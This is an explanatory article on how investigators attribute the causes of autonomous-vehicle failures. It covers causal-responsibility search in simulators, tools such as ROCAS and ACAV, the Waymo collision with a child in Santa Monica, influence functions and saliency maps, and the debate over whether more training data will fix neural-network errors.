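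In their work on necessary causes, Yaacov and colleagues tested 15 track designs with 15 to 19 obstacles and 100 crashes per design. The ranked search needed fewer simulation runs on average than an exhaustive search for every design and number of obstacles, with reductions ranging from about 5% to 78%.

They then used the necessary causes to look for a similar scene in which the crash didn't happen. In LiteRacer they always found one within 400 runs, but so did random search. In the harder MetaDrive scenes they succeeded more often than random search or DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from passing and failing runs. The scenes they found were also closer to the original in almost every setting, which makes it easier to see what mattered.

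In the other study, Yaacov and colleagues tried to improve the ranking. In one of their examples, removing any one of five obstacles prevented the crash, so all five tied with a responsibility of 1. They instead scored each obstacle as 1 / (1 + d), where d is the smallest change in the obstacles' positions that alters the outcome. The scores then ranged from 0.36 to 0.90, and the top three obstacles were the ones that could cause the crash by themselves.

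They tested this on scenes with 10 to 14 obstacles and worked out all the sufficient causes of each crash to check how early each ranking listed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the old ranking scored between 0.08 and 0.41 and the new one between 0.19 and 0.46. The new ranking did better in 74 of 75 settings and tied in the other.

These crashes had no planted cause, but the researchers could still check an explanation by rerunning the simulation without the obstacles to see whether the outcome changed. However, the definition requires only that the car fail in a different way, so a crash into another obstacle would also count as a change.

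The methods identify what ISO 21448 calls a triggering condition, such as a certain arrangement of obstacles, but not what was wrong with the network. They also assume that only the surroundings vary between runs, which is reasonable in a simulator but much less so on a road.

### Responsibility among several machines

Du and Chen apply the definition to groups of robots, software agents and human supervisors that send each other commands. Each participant signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on, so an investigator can detect forged or missing log entries. The model also includes missing safeguards as variables, such as a stop command that a supervisor should have sent.

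The method first discards commands whose effects never reached the accident. It scores each remaining command as 1 / (|X| + |W|), where |X| is the number of variables in the cause and |W| is the number in the witness. If two commands were each enough to cause the accident, each scores ½. The method then reruns the event without each supposed cause and reports that cause only if the risk of the accident falls.

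The paper tests this method on its own benchmark, CulpaBench, which consists of simulated accidents with planted causes. The method recovered the correct responsibility in every case. Language models that judged the same accidents had average errors between 0.30 and 0.34, where lower is better. They also named a culprit in every run of the accidents that had no culprit, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer.

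The benchmark calculates the correct answers from the same theory of causation that the method uses, so the perfect score shows only that the method computes the definition properly. The poor results of the language models are more informative, because a format that requires one culprit can't describe a shared cause.

Du and Chen add a separate test of duty, under which a participant is culpable only if it also broke a rule that applied to it. When they changed the rules but not the causal facts, the finding on culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. The disagreement over Tesla and Ford was also about duty rather than causal facts.

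### ROCAS and ACAV

The studies with obstacles search the scene for causes. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, search both the scene and the driving software's settings. Their tool works in four phases:

1. It rebuilds the accident in a simulator from the recorded positions of the car and surrounding objects.
2. It changes the scene as little as possible until the accident disappears, which identifies the triggering object.
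3. It compares the messages between software modules in the two runs to find the first module that behaved differently.
4. It restores the scene and changes that module's settings until the accident disappears again.

The third phase saves a lot of time because Apollo, the open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, has more than 1,100 settings, and an ordinary graphics card can run only one simulation at a time.

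In the paper's main example, a driving system called LAV stopped suddenly in a roundabout, where another vehicle could have hit it from behind. When a red truck was removed from the scene, the car drove on. LAV uses a neural network to estimate from camera images the probability that the car needs to brake. The truck looked enough like a red traffic light to raise the estimate to about 0.2, and the software braked at anything above 0.1. The car drove through when the threshold was set to 0.5, but a higher speed limit made no difference.

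Feng and colleagues attribute the stop to a misconfigured threshold. The replay supports only the narrower claim that a higher threshold would have prevented this stop. A higher threshold might also make the car ignore some real red lights. Retraining the network on red trucks might have prevented the stop too, but the search covers only settings, so it can't identify the network's training as the cause.

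They evaluated the tool on 144 accidents of 12 types and report that it found the responsible setting for each. They count a setting as responsible if the smallest change that prevents the accident involves it. This criterion can be applied without knowing the true cause in advance, but it can't distinguish a change that corrects a fault from one that compensates for a fault elsewhere.

ACAV, a tool that Sun, Poskitt and colleagues presented in 2024, analyzes recordings of accidents involving Apollo. It discards the parts unrelated to the accident, then uses safety rules to find the moments when the car became unsafe and the events that led to them. It identified a causal event in about 94% of 110 accidents from an automated testing program. The causes weren't known in advance, so this figure measures how often the tool gave an answer, and some of the answers may have been wrong.

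The researchers also planted faults in Apollo and collected 1,206 recordings of accidents, so they knew the cause of each one. ACAV identified the cause correctly in about 96% of the accidents that came from prediction errors and 86% of those that came from planning errors. This is a more demanding test, although planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones.

### Ranking hypotheses from one recording

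Engineers often can't rebuild an accident in a simulator. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for Volvo's driverless mining trucks that works without rerunning the accident. It starts with a short incident report and several gigabytes of recordings from the truck. The time in the report can be minutes off, and its writer sometimes adds a mistaken theory.

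Conventional software first narrows down the time and selects the relevant signals. Up to five language-model analysts then study the incident separately, each using a different established method, such as working backwards from the failure through the conditions that could have produced it. Only one receives the reporter's theory. The system merges similar explanations and ranks an explanation higher if several analysts reached it.

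The test used 12 incidents that Volvo had already solved. The models had access to the code as it was just before the repair, but nothing later. The baseline was a single language-model agent with the same model and tools.

| Measure | Several analysts | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct module in the top three explanations | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Correct file | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Correct function | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
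| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

A lead of two cases out of 12 could easily be chance, as the authors acknowledge. The larger system also used about nine times as much computing, so the study can't separate the benefit of the design from that of the extra computing.

Two Volvo engineers who knew the repairs also judged the larger system's top three explanations. One accepted an explanation in nine cases and the other in four. They gave the same score to 31% of the explanations. In three cases the system identified the right file or module, but neither engineer accepted its explanation of what had gone wrong. Finding the right place in the code is therefore only weak evidence that a tool has found the cause.

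In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp, and drove onto it in some repeated runs. The truck had briefly gone too fast, which switched off the software's search for ground it couldn't drive on, but the reporter, who had noticed the excess speed, blamed the speed control. The single agent followed the reporter's theory in all three of its explanations. In the larger system, an analyst that hadn't seen the theory found the defect, but the system ranked it third because no other analyst had found it.

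Withholding the theory from every analyst would also have been a mistake, because in another case the analyst that received it produced the only explanation that both engineers gave the top score.

The true cause of each fault was treated as known in advance because Volvo had already repaired the fault. As with recalls, though, a repair doesn't prove the cause. The reported defects also seem to lie in rules that people wrote, such as a faulty condition or a state that the software didn't reset, so we can learn little from the results about how well such a system would trace an error in a neural network.

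### The collision in Santa Monica

Some counterfactuals replace the whole driver instead of one part of the software. On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how she got out of a car in a queue of five and ran into the road between that car and the Chevrolet Suburban in front of it. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph.

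According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo said its peer-reviewed model predicted that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the impact had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with that driver.

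Waymo has an interest in the result, and the result is sensitive to the reaction time in the model. By a rough calculation, if the car and the modeled human driver both braked at 8 m/s², the human would have started braking about a quarter of a second after the car. A driver who reacted a tenth of a second sooner than the modeled one would have hit her at about 12 mph instead of 14.

NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the collision. The agency is examining what the car did after the impact and whether it had been cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby, including whether it kept to the speed limit.

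Waymo's comparison puts the human in the car's position, at the car's speed, when the child appears, so it tests how quickly the car reacted. NHTSA is asking about the preceding seconds, when a careful driver might have slowed down because a child could run out. Koopman had objected to the human-driver comparison in the Cruise case for much the same reason.

Different drivers can do better under the two counterfactuals. Braking at a steady rate over a fixed distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. The Waymo's braking reduced it by at least 17² − 6² = 253, while the modelled human's reduced it by 17² − 14² = 93.

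| Approach speed | Impact with the Waymo's braking | Impact with the modelled human's braking |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Under 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | None | 11 mph |
| 10 mph | None | Under 3 mph |

So a human driver approaching at 10 mph, with the slower reactions in Waymo's model, might have hit the child more gently than the Waymo, which approached at 17 mph. This calculation assumes she would have run out the same distance ahead of the car. But a slower car would have been further back when she ran out, and she might have crossed before it arrived.

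The speed limit doesn't settle whether 17 mph was too fast. The NTSB places the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph one. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* inferred that the car had probably been above the 15 mph limit moments earlier. That is possible, but the car had just turned from a stop sign, and gentle acceleration after the boundary could have taken it from 15 to 17 mph. The car's logs should show its speed at the boundary.

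Even if the car obeyed both limits, NHTSA could find that it should have slowed for the queue of cars dropping off children. Investigators could use a replay to estimate what would have happened at 10 mph. They would still need a standard for how slowly a careful driver should pass such a queue, and they couldn't get that from the logs.

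## Why errors of a neural network are hard to attribute

Replay and substitution can establish that a crash depended on a neural network's wrong output, but not why the network produced it. Investigators could point to the rule MCAS followed when it pushed the nose down, but a neural network has no such rule. It has millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on a large set of examples. Any example can affect any parameter, and engineers can rarely say what a single parameter does.

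### Five possible causes of one wrong label

If a network labels a road worker holding a stop sign as a signpost and the car drives on, the mistake could have at least five explanations.

| Possible cause | What happened in this case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing training cases | The training pictures showed almost no workers holding signs | Collect or generate such pictures |
| Wrong labels | The people labelling the pictures marked the sign and overlooked the worker | Correct the labels |
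| Ambiguous input | The worker's dark clothes blended into a truck behind, so even a person couldn't tell from the picture | Add a sensor, or slow down when unsure |
| Underspecification | Workers with signs always stood beside cones in training, so the network could rely on the cones | Add pictures of workers without cones |
| Change between versions | An older version recognised such workers, but retraining for another purpose changed that | Compare the versions and restore the old behaviour |

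Underspecification means that many different networks can fit the same training data equally well, agreeing on common scenes but differing on rare ones. The random starting parameters may determine which of these networks training produces. Ordinary tests often miss the problem because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, test data often contain the same coincidences as the training data. If every worker in both the training and test pictures stands beside cones, a network that detects only cones will pass the test.

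Wrong labels are common in large datasets. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) attributes them to automatic labelling rules and non-expert workers on tight budgets. The correct action can also be ambiguous. *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail*, by the driving-system developer Mobileye, notes that several actions may be reasonable in one scene, while the recording shows only the one the driver chose.

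These causes can combine. Waymo's school-bus failures appeared after a new release, but the release date didn't explain why the new predictions were wrong.

### Retraining without the suspected data

The most direct way to test whether particular training examples caused an error is to remove them, retrain the network and see whether the error disappears. Testing each example separately would take one training run per example, which is usually too expensive. Retraining also uses new random numbers, which alone can change the network's output, so engineers would have to compare several networks trained with the examples to several trained without them. And if 500 pictures share the same labelling mistake, removing one of them will probably change nothing.

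In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed whole groups of examples from the training data of small language models. In one experiment, they deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as a city and its country. They also deleted sentences that mentioned only one half, unless that half was very common. On multiple-choice questions about facts that Wikipedia covered, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Most of the correct answers evidently came from other sentences or from guesses based on general patterns.

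A driving network's response to a rare scene, such as a person pushing a bicycle, might depend on training examples that don't show that scene. If so, engineers who removed every picture of people pushing bicycles from the training data couldn't be sure they had removed everything that shaped the response.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a training example without retraining. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted the method from statistics to neural networks in 2017. In the form that Sindlinger and colleagues use, the influence of a training example z on a scene z′ is:

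I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ\*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ\*, z)

L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is, and θ\* is the network's parameters after training. Reading from the right, ∇L(θ\*, z) describes how the loss on the training example z would change if each parameter moved slightly. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around θ\*, or roughly how quickly that loss rises as the parameters move away from θ\*. Multiplying ∇L(θ\*, z) by the inverse of H estimates which way and how far the parameters would shift if the example counted for slightly less in training. The first term converts that shift into a change in the loss on the scene z′.

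A positive score means the loss on the scene would rise without the example, so the example helped. A negative score means the example hurt. Some papers write the formula with a minus sign because they calculate the effect of giving the example more weight.

For example, suppose a model with one parameter predicts the same walking speed for every pedestrian, and its loss is half the squared error. Nine training examples are labelled 1.5 metres per second, and one is wrongly labelled 5. Training sets the prediction to the average, 1.85. For a new pedestrian walking at 1.5, the slope of the loss is 1.85 − 1.5 = 0.35. The slope is also 0.35 for each correct label, but 1.85 − 5 = −3.15 for the wrong one. Because the curvature is 1, a label's influence is its slope multiplied by the new pedestrian's slope. This is 0.35 × −3.15, or about −1.10, for the wrong label and 0.35 × 0.35, or about 0.12,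 for each correct label.

The formula correctly identifies the training example responsible for the error. But dividing that example's score by ten, the number of training examples, predicts that removing it would cut the loss by 0.11, when the whole loss was only 0.06. The estimate is too large because the formula assumes that the loss changes along a straight line, when it actually follows a curve.

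The formula has worse problems with neural networks. It assumes that training stopped at a point where the loss rises in every direction, but engineers often stop earlier, where the loss may be flat or fall in some directions. The Hessian is also too large to calculate. For a driving model with 92 million parameters, it would have more than 8 quadrillion entries, so researchers use approximations.

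*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) argues that methods for estimating a training example's influence often disagree because they estimate different things. For instance, one method may estimate the effect of giving an example slightly less weight, while another estimates the effect of deleting it. Better approximations therefore wouldn't remove every disagreement.

### Can influence functions find a planted cause?

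Researchers can test an attribution method by introducing a known cause of error and checking whether the method finds it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *IF-CPS* with small neural controllers for six simulated systems, including a pendulum, a quadrotor drone and a chemical reactor. Each controller learned by copying 100 demonstrations, after the researchers had made 5% to 20% of them faulty. They scored each method on how well it ranked faulty demonstrations above sound ones. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is expected from guessing, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards.

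The standard influence function's average score was below 0.5 in 11 of the 24 settings. In several others it averaged 0.67 over three runs, with a spread consistent with two perfect rankings and one completely reversed ranking. An investigator with a single failed controller wouldn't know whether their ranking was correct or reversed.

Li and colleagues did better with a version adapted to machines that move. A steering error changes what the machine encounters next, so they gave more weight to moments when a small disturbance would grow. They also measured influence on violations of safety limits as well as on prediction errors. Their version averaged above 0.5 in 22 of the 24 settings, but its results still varied widely between runs, and part of it requires a good model of how the machine moves. The controllers were also tiny compared with a driving network.

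Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations on language models, using questions that a model could answer only if its training data included the relevant sentences. The results depended heavily on what the model had learned. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the pattern. The best figure was 35% for facts and 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", although an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences for the pronouns every time.

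Many of the other highly ranked sentences were related to the question. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, such as the city without its country. In driving, an influence function might return pictures of bicycles, or of people at night, when the error came from a lack of pictures of people pushing bicycles. Engineers could use these results to decide what to test in a retraining experiment, but not to establish the cause.

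### Saliency maps and internal representations

A saliency map colours the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's output. After a crash, such a map might highlight the cones beside a road worker, suggesting that the network relied on them.

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested that inference with pictures of cats and dogs. One training set had a faint watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, making it a useful clue. In another, half of the dogs and half of the cats had the watermark, so it was no help in telling them apart. A third set had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first set used the clue. On the same scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.92 on test pictures with the same pattern, higher than the other networks scored on pictures that matched their own training sets. Their score fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally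 common on cats and dogs.

The maps from five popular saliency methods hardly differed between these networks. The methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance whether or not the network had learned to use it. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance. Whether the network had learned to treat the watermark as a clue or as a meaningless mark explained only 2% or 3%. A simple edge detector, which does not use the network at all, produced similar maps. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) describes earlier tests in which edge detectors sometimes found planted shapes better than explanation methods did.

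Cones and reflective vests have bright colours and sharp edges, so a saliency map made after a crash could highlight them even if they had no effect on the network's output.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports better results on sound recordings, using a method that looks for patterns that recur across explanations. The networks learned four of the five misleading clues planted for the test. The method clearly identified three of these four, described the other too vaguely, and raised no false alarms. This is encouraging, but four clues are a small sample, and an accident investigator often has only one failure to examine.

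Other methods use the network's internal signals. Engineers can train a small model, called a probe, to estimate a particular quantity from these signals. The self-driving developer Motional and researchers at MIT have proposed a related method that translates a driving network's signals into concepts people understand.

A probe can read information that the network holds but never uses. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) also found that internal access may add little for predicting failures. A probe inside one driving planner scored 0.87 at predicting them, while a monitor that used only the car's motion, its driving command and the planned path scored 0.92. To show that a signal matters, engineers have to substitute a different value for it inside the network and see whether the car's path changes.

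### When one network does the whole job

Substitution requires separate parts with outputs that investigators can replace, such as the list of objects that perception passes to the planner. An end-to-end driving model uses one network to map sensor data to a path, or directly to steering and braking. Its internal signals are long rows of numbers, and nobody can write down the correct values to replace them. According to *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), many existing debugging methods require access to separate modules, so they don't work on such models.

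An end-to-end design replaces the separate parts of a driving system with one network. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes this design as simpler, with fewer components, but names its lack of interpretability as a significant challenge. Alex Kendall, who heads the British developer Wayve, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that his company has promoted the design for ten years.

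Some end-to-end models still produce a list of detected objects along the way, which investigators can check. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) used these lists to sort the collisions of two research planners, DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive, in a photorealistic simulator. They counted the other vehicle as detected if it appeared in the planner's own detections at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres. Each planner had detected the other vehicle in about 96% of its collisions, so they concluded that the planners mostly failed at planning.

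But a network can detect a vehicle and still get its speed or direction wrong, and the planning part of these networks uses internal signals as well as the list. Seyam and colleagues built something close to a substitution test, though for another purpose, by connecting a copy of each planner's planning part to the true positions of everything in the scene. On recordings of ordinary driving, this copy repeated only 57% of SparseDrive's collisions and 54% of DiffusionDrive's. Some of the other collisions may have disappeared because the copy was imperfect, but others may have depended on errors in perception. The 96% figure is therefore better read as the share of collisions in which the planner had some record of the vehicle than as the share caused by planning.

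The researchers then generated 50 dangerous scenes for each planner and retrained only its planning part. They kept only scenes in which some path could still clear the other vehicle after a one-second reaction. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 28.0% to 12.2%, and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 19.2%. The same kind of network avoided many of these collisions after retraining, so those collisions didn't come from an intrinsic limit. Missing training cases are a plausible cause, because dangerous encounters make up less than 0.03% of real driving time.

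The two planners needed different training scenes. DiffusionDrive was weak mainly against vehicles cutting in, while SparseDrive also had trouble with oncoming and braking vehicles. When DiffusionDrive trained on SparseDrive's scenes, its collision rate fell by only 6.7 percentage points instead of 18.3. The tested versions of both planners were built on the same driving dataset, so the data alone don't explain where each one failed. Underspecification could account for some of the difference, and the planners' designs for the rest.

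Engineers can also study a network from the outside. *What Do They See?* (2026) removes one object at a time from a scene and measures how far the model's planned paths move, much as Yaacov and colleagues removed obstacles from a track. This shows which objects affected the path, but not whether the network recognised them correctly. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) finds that certain patterns in how three planners depend on their cameras are associated with larger path errors and a higher risk of collision. Engineers could use such patterns as a warning about a planner, but the patterns would not explain why it fails.

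### Four tests for an intrinsic limit

Four practical questions can help investigators decide whether a failure was an intrinsic limit.

| Question | Answer that supports a limit | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Did the sensors record the needed information? | No, and no available sensor of that kind would have | The sensor was badly placed, dirty or too coarse |
| Does the error persist with more data and other models? | Yes, and it stops shrinking as relevant data are added | The new data have the same gaps or wrong labels |
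| Does another system handle the same scene? | None does | All the systems share similar sensors or training data |
| Does the repair hold in use? | The failure returns after each repair | The repairs addressed the wrong cause |

The first question is whether the failure reflects a limit of sensing or a limit of learning. Ingenuity's camera recorded too few features on the sand, so no amount of training would have helped software that used only those pictures. If a person can see the hazard in the recorded image, however, the image contains the necessary information, and any limit would have to lie in what networks can learn from it. The image may also contain that information when a person can't see the hazard, because software can sometimes extract details that people miss.

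To test whether more data would reduce the error, engineers can train the same network on increasing amounts of relevant data and plot the results. A slowly falling curve suggests that the network can improve but would need much more data. A curve that flattens well above zero is better evidence of a limit, although a different architecture might still do better.

One success by another system can be enough to refute the claim that a failure was caused by a technical limit, provided the two systems use similar sensors. One example is the production Volvo that braked for a dummy pushing a bicycle.

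The fourth takes the longest to check because checking for a rare failure requires many encounters. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses again after the cars were repaired, but at least one of those cases involved a wrong answer from a remote agent, so the recurrence doesn't establish that the failures came from a limit of the network.

Investigators can seldom answer all four questions from one accident. In the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash, the Ford was only about 100 feet from the stopped car, too close to stop, when the camera saved its picture of the car. The published data don't show what the camera had recorded earlier. Testing the network with more data would require access to it and its training set. To compare other cars, someone would have to rebuild the scene and drive them through it at the same speed in the dark. There was also no record of how a repaired version performed.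 Investigators could therefore say that this system failed to respond in time, but not that every system of its kind would fail.

### Will more data cure the failures?

Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people and automated systems work together, doubts that more data will be enough. In Marketplace's *Self-driving cars might never be able to drive themselves*, an interview from her time at Duke University, she said that a network shown a million pictures of stop signs learns what a stop sign is from those pictures. She objected that this isn't learning in the ordinary sense, which would carry over to signs that look different. An essay in Communications of the ACM, written soon after California approved round-the-clock robotaxi service in San Francisco in 2023, similarly argued that the safety of driverless cars depended too much on "the vagaries of data, and not enough on reasoning".

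Critics argue that even if engineers add every failed scene to the training data, the network will still fail on the next unfamiliar one. Developers reply that unfamiliar scenes become rarer as they find and fix failures, and that networks can generalise. Tech Brew (2026) reports the claim that end-to-end systems can handle situations they have never encountered.

The best recent evidence for the sceptics is that Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones again after the June update, even though the company had more driverless experience than almost any competitor. But the cause may have been how the software ranked hazards rather than perception. The watermark experiment supports the sceptics more directly on one point, because networks learned a misleading clue and scored well until it stopped working. However, the experiment used pictures of cats and dogs, and in that case more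 varied pictures would have fixed the problem.

For the developers, Seyam and colleagues provide the clearest controlled result, in which retraining on 50 well-chosen scenes roughly halved the collisions. Each scene had only one threatening vehicle and no threatening pedestrians or cyclists, so the result is little evidence about the perception failures that worry Cummings. Head-on encounters remained the hardest kind after retraining.

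Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) worked with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto on *CorrectAD*, which automates the whole cycle of finding and fixing failures. A vision-language model, which can describe pictures in words, diagnosed each failure, and a video generator produced similar scenes for retraining. They report correcting 62.5% of failure cases on a public dataset and 49.8% on the company's own. The paper defines its failure cases on training data, so these shares may overstate the benefit in new scenes. On separate validation data, the average collision rate fell from 0.31% to 0.19% for one planner, but only from 0.22% to 0.20% for another.

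Developers also point to their safety records. Waymo estimates that its cars had prevented injuries to at least 841 people over 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Even if that estimate is accurate, a fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still be unable to learn to handle a certain kind of scene.

Developers disagree about the remedy. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems couldn't meet the company's safety standard at its scale. He also said that better AI can't make up for what the sensors miss. The first lesson in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) is that a car needs several types of sensor. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, because rivals such as Tesla use only cameras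 and end-to-end networks. Still, Waymo is conceding part of the sceptics' case, since its argument implies that more training data alone wouldn't be enough.

Cummings and the developers disagree about how quickly new kinds of failure will keep appearing, though both could accept that a particular failure can be fixed. A developer could provide evidence by publishing how many previously unknown kinds of failure its fleet encounters per million miles, counted the same way each year and in comparable driving conditions. A steady fall would support the developers, while a constant rate despite repeated retraining would support Cummings. This rate can't be calculated from recall filings, because they list only the failures that a company judged serious enough to report.
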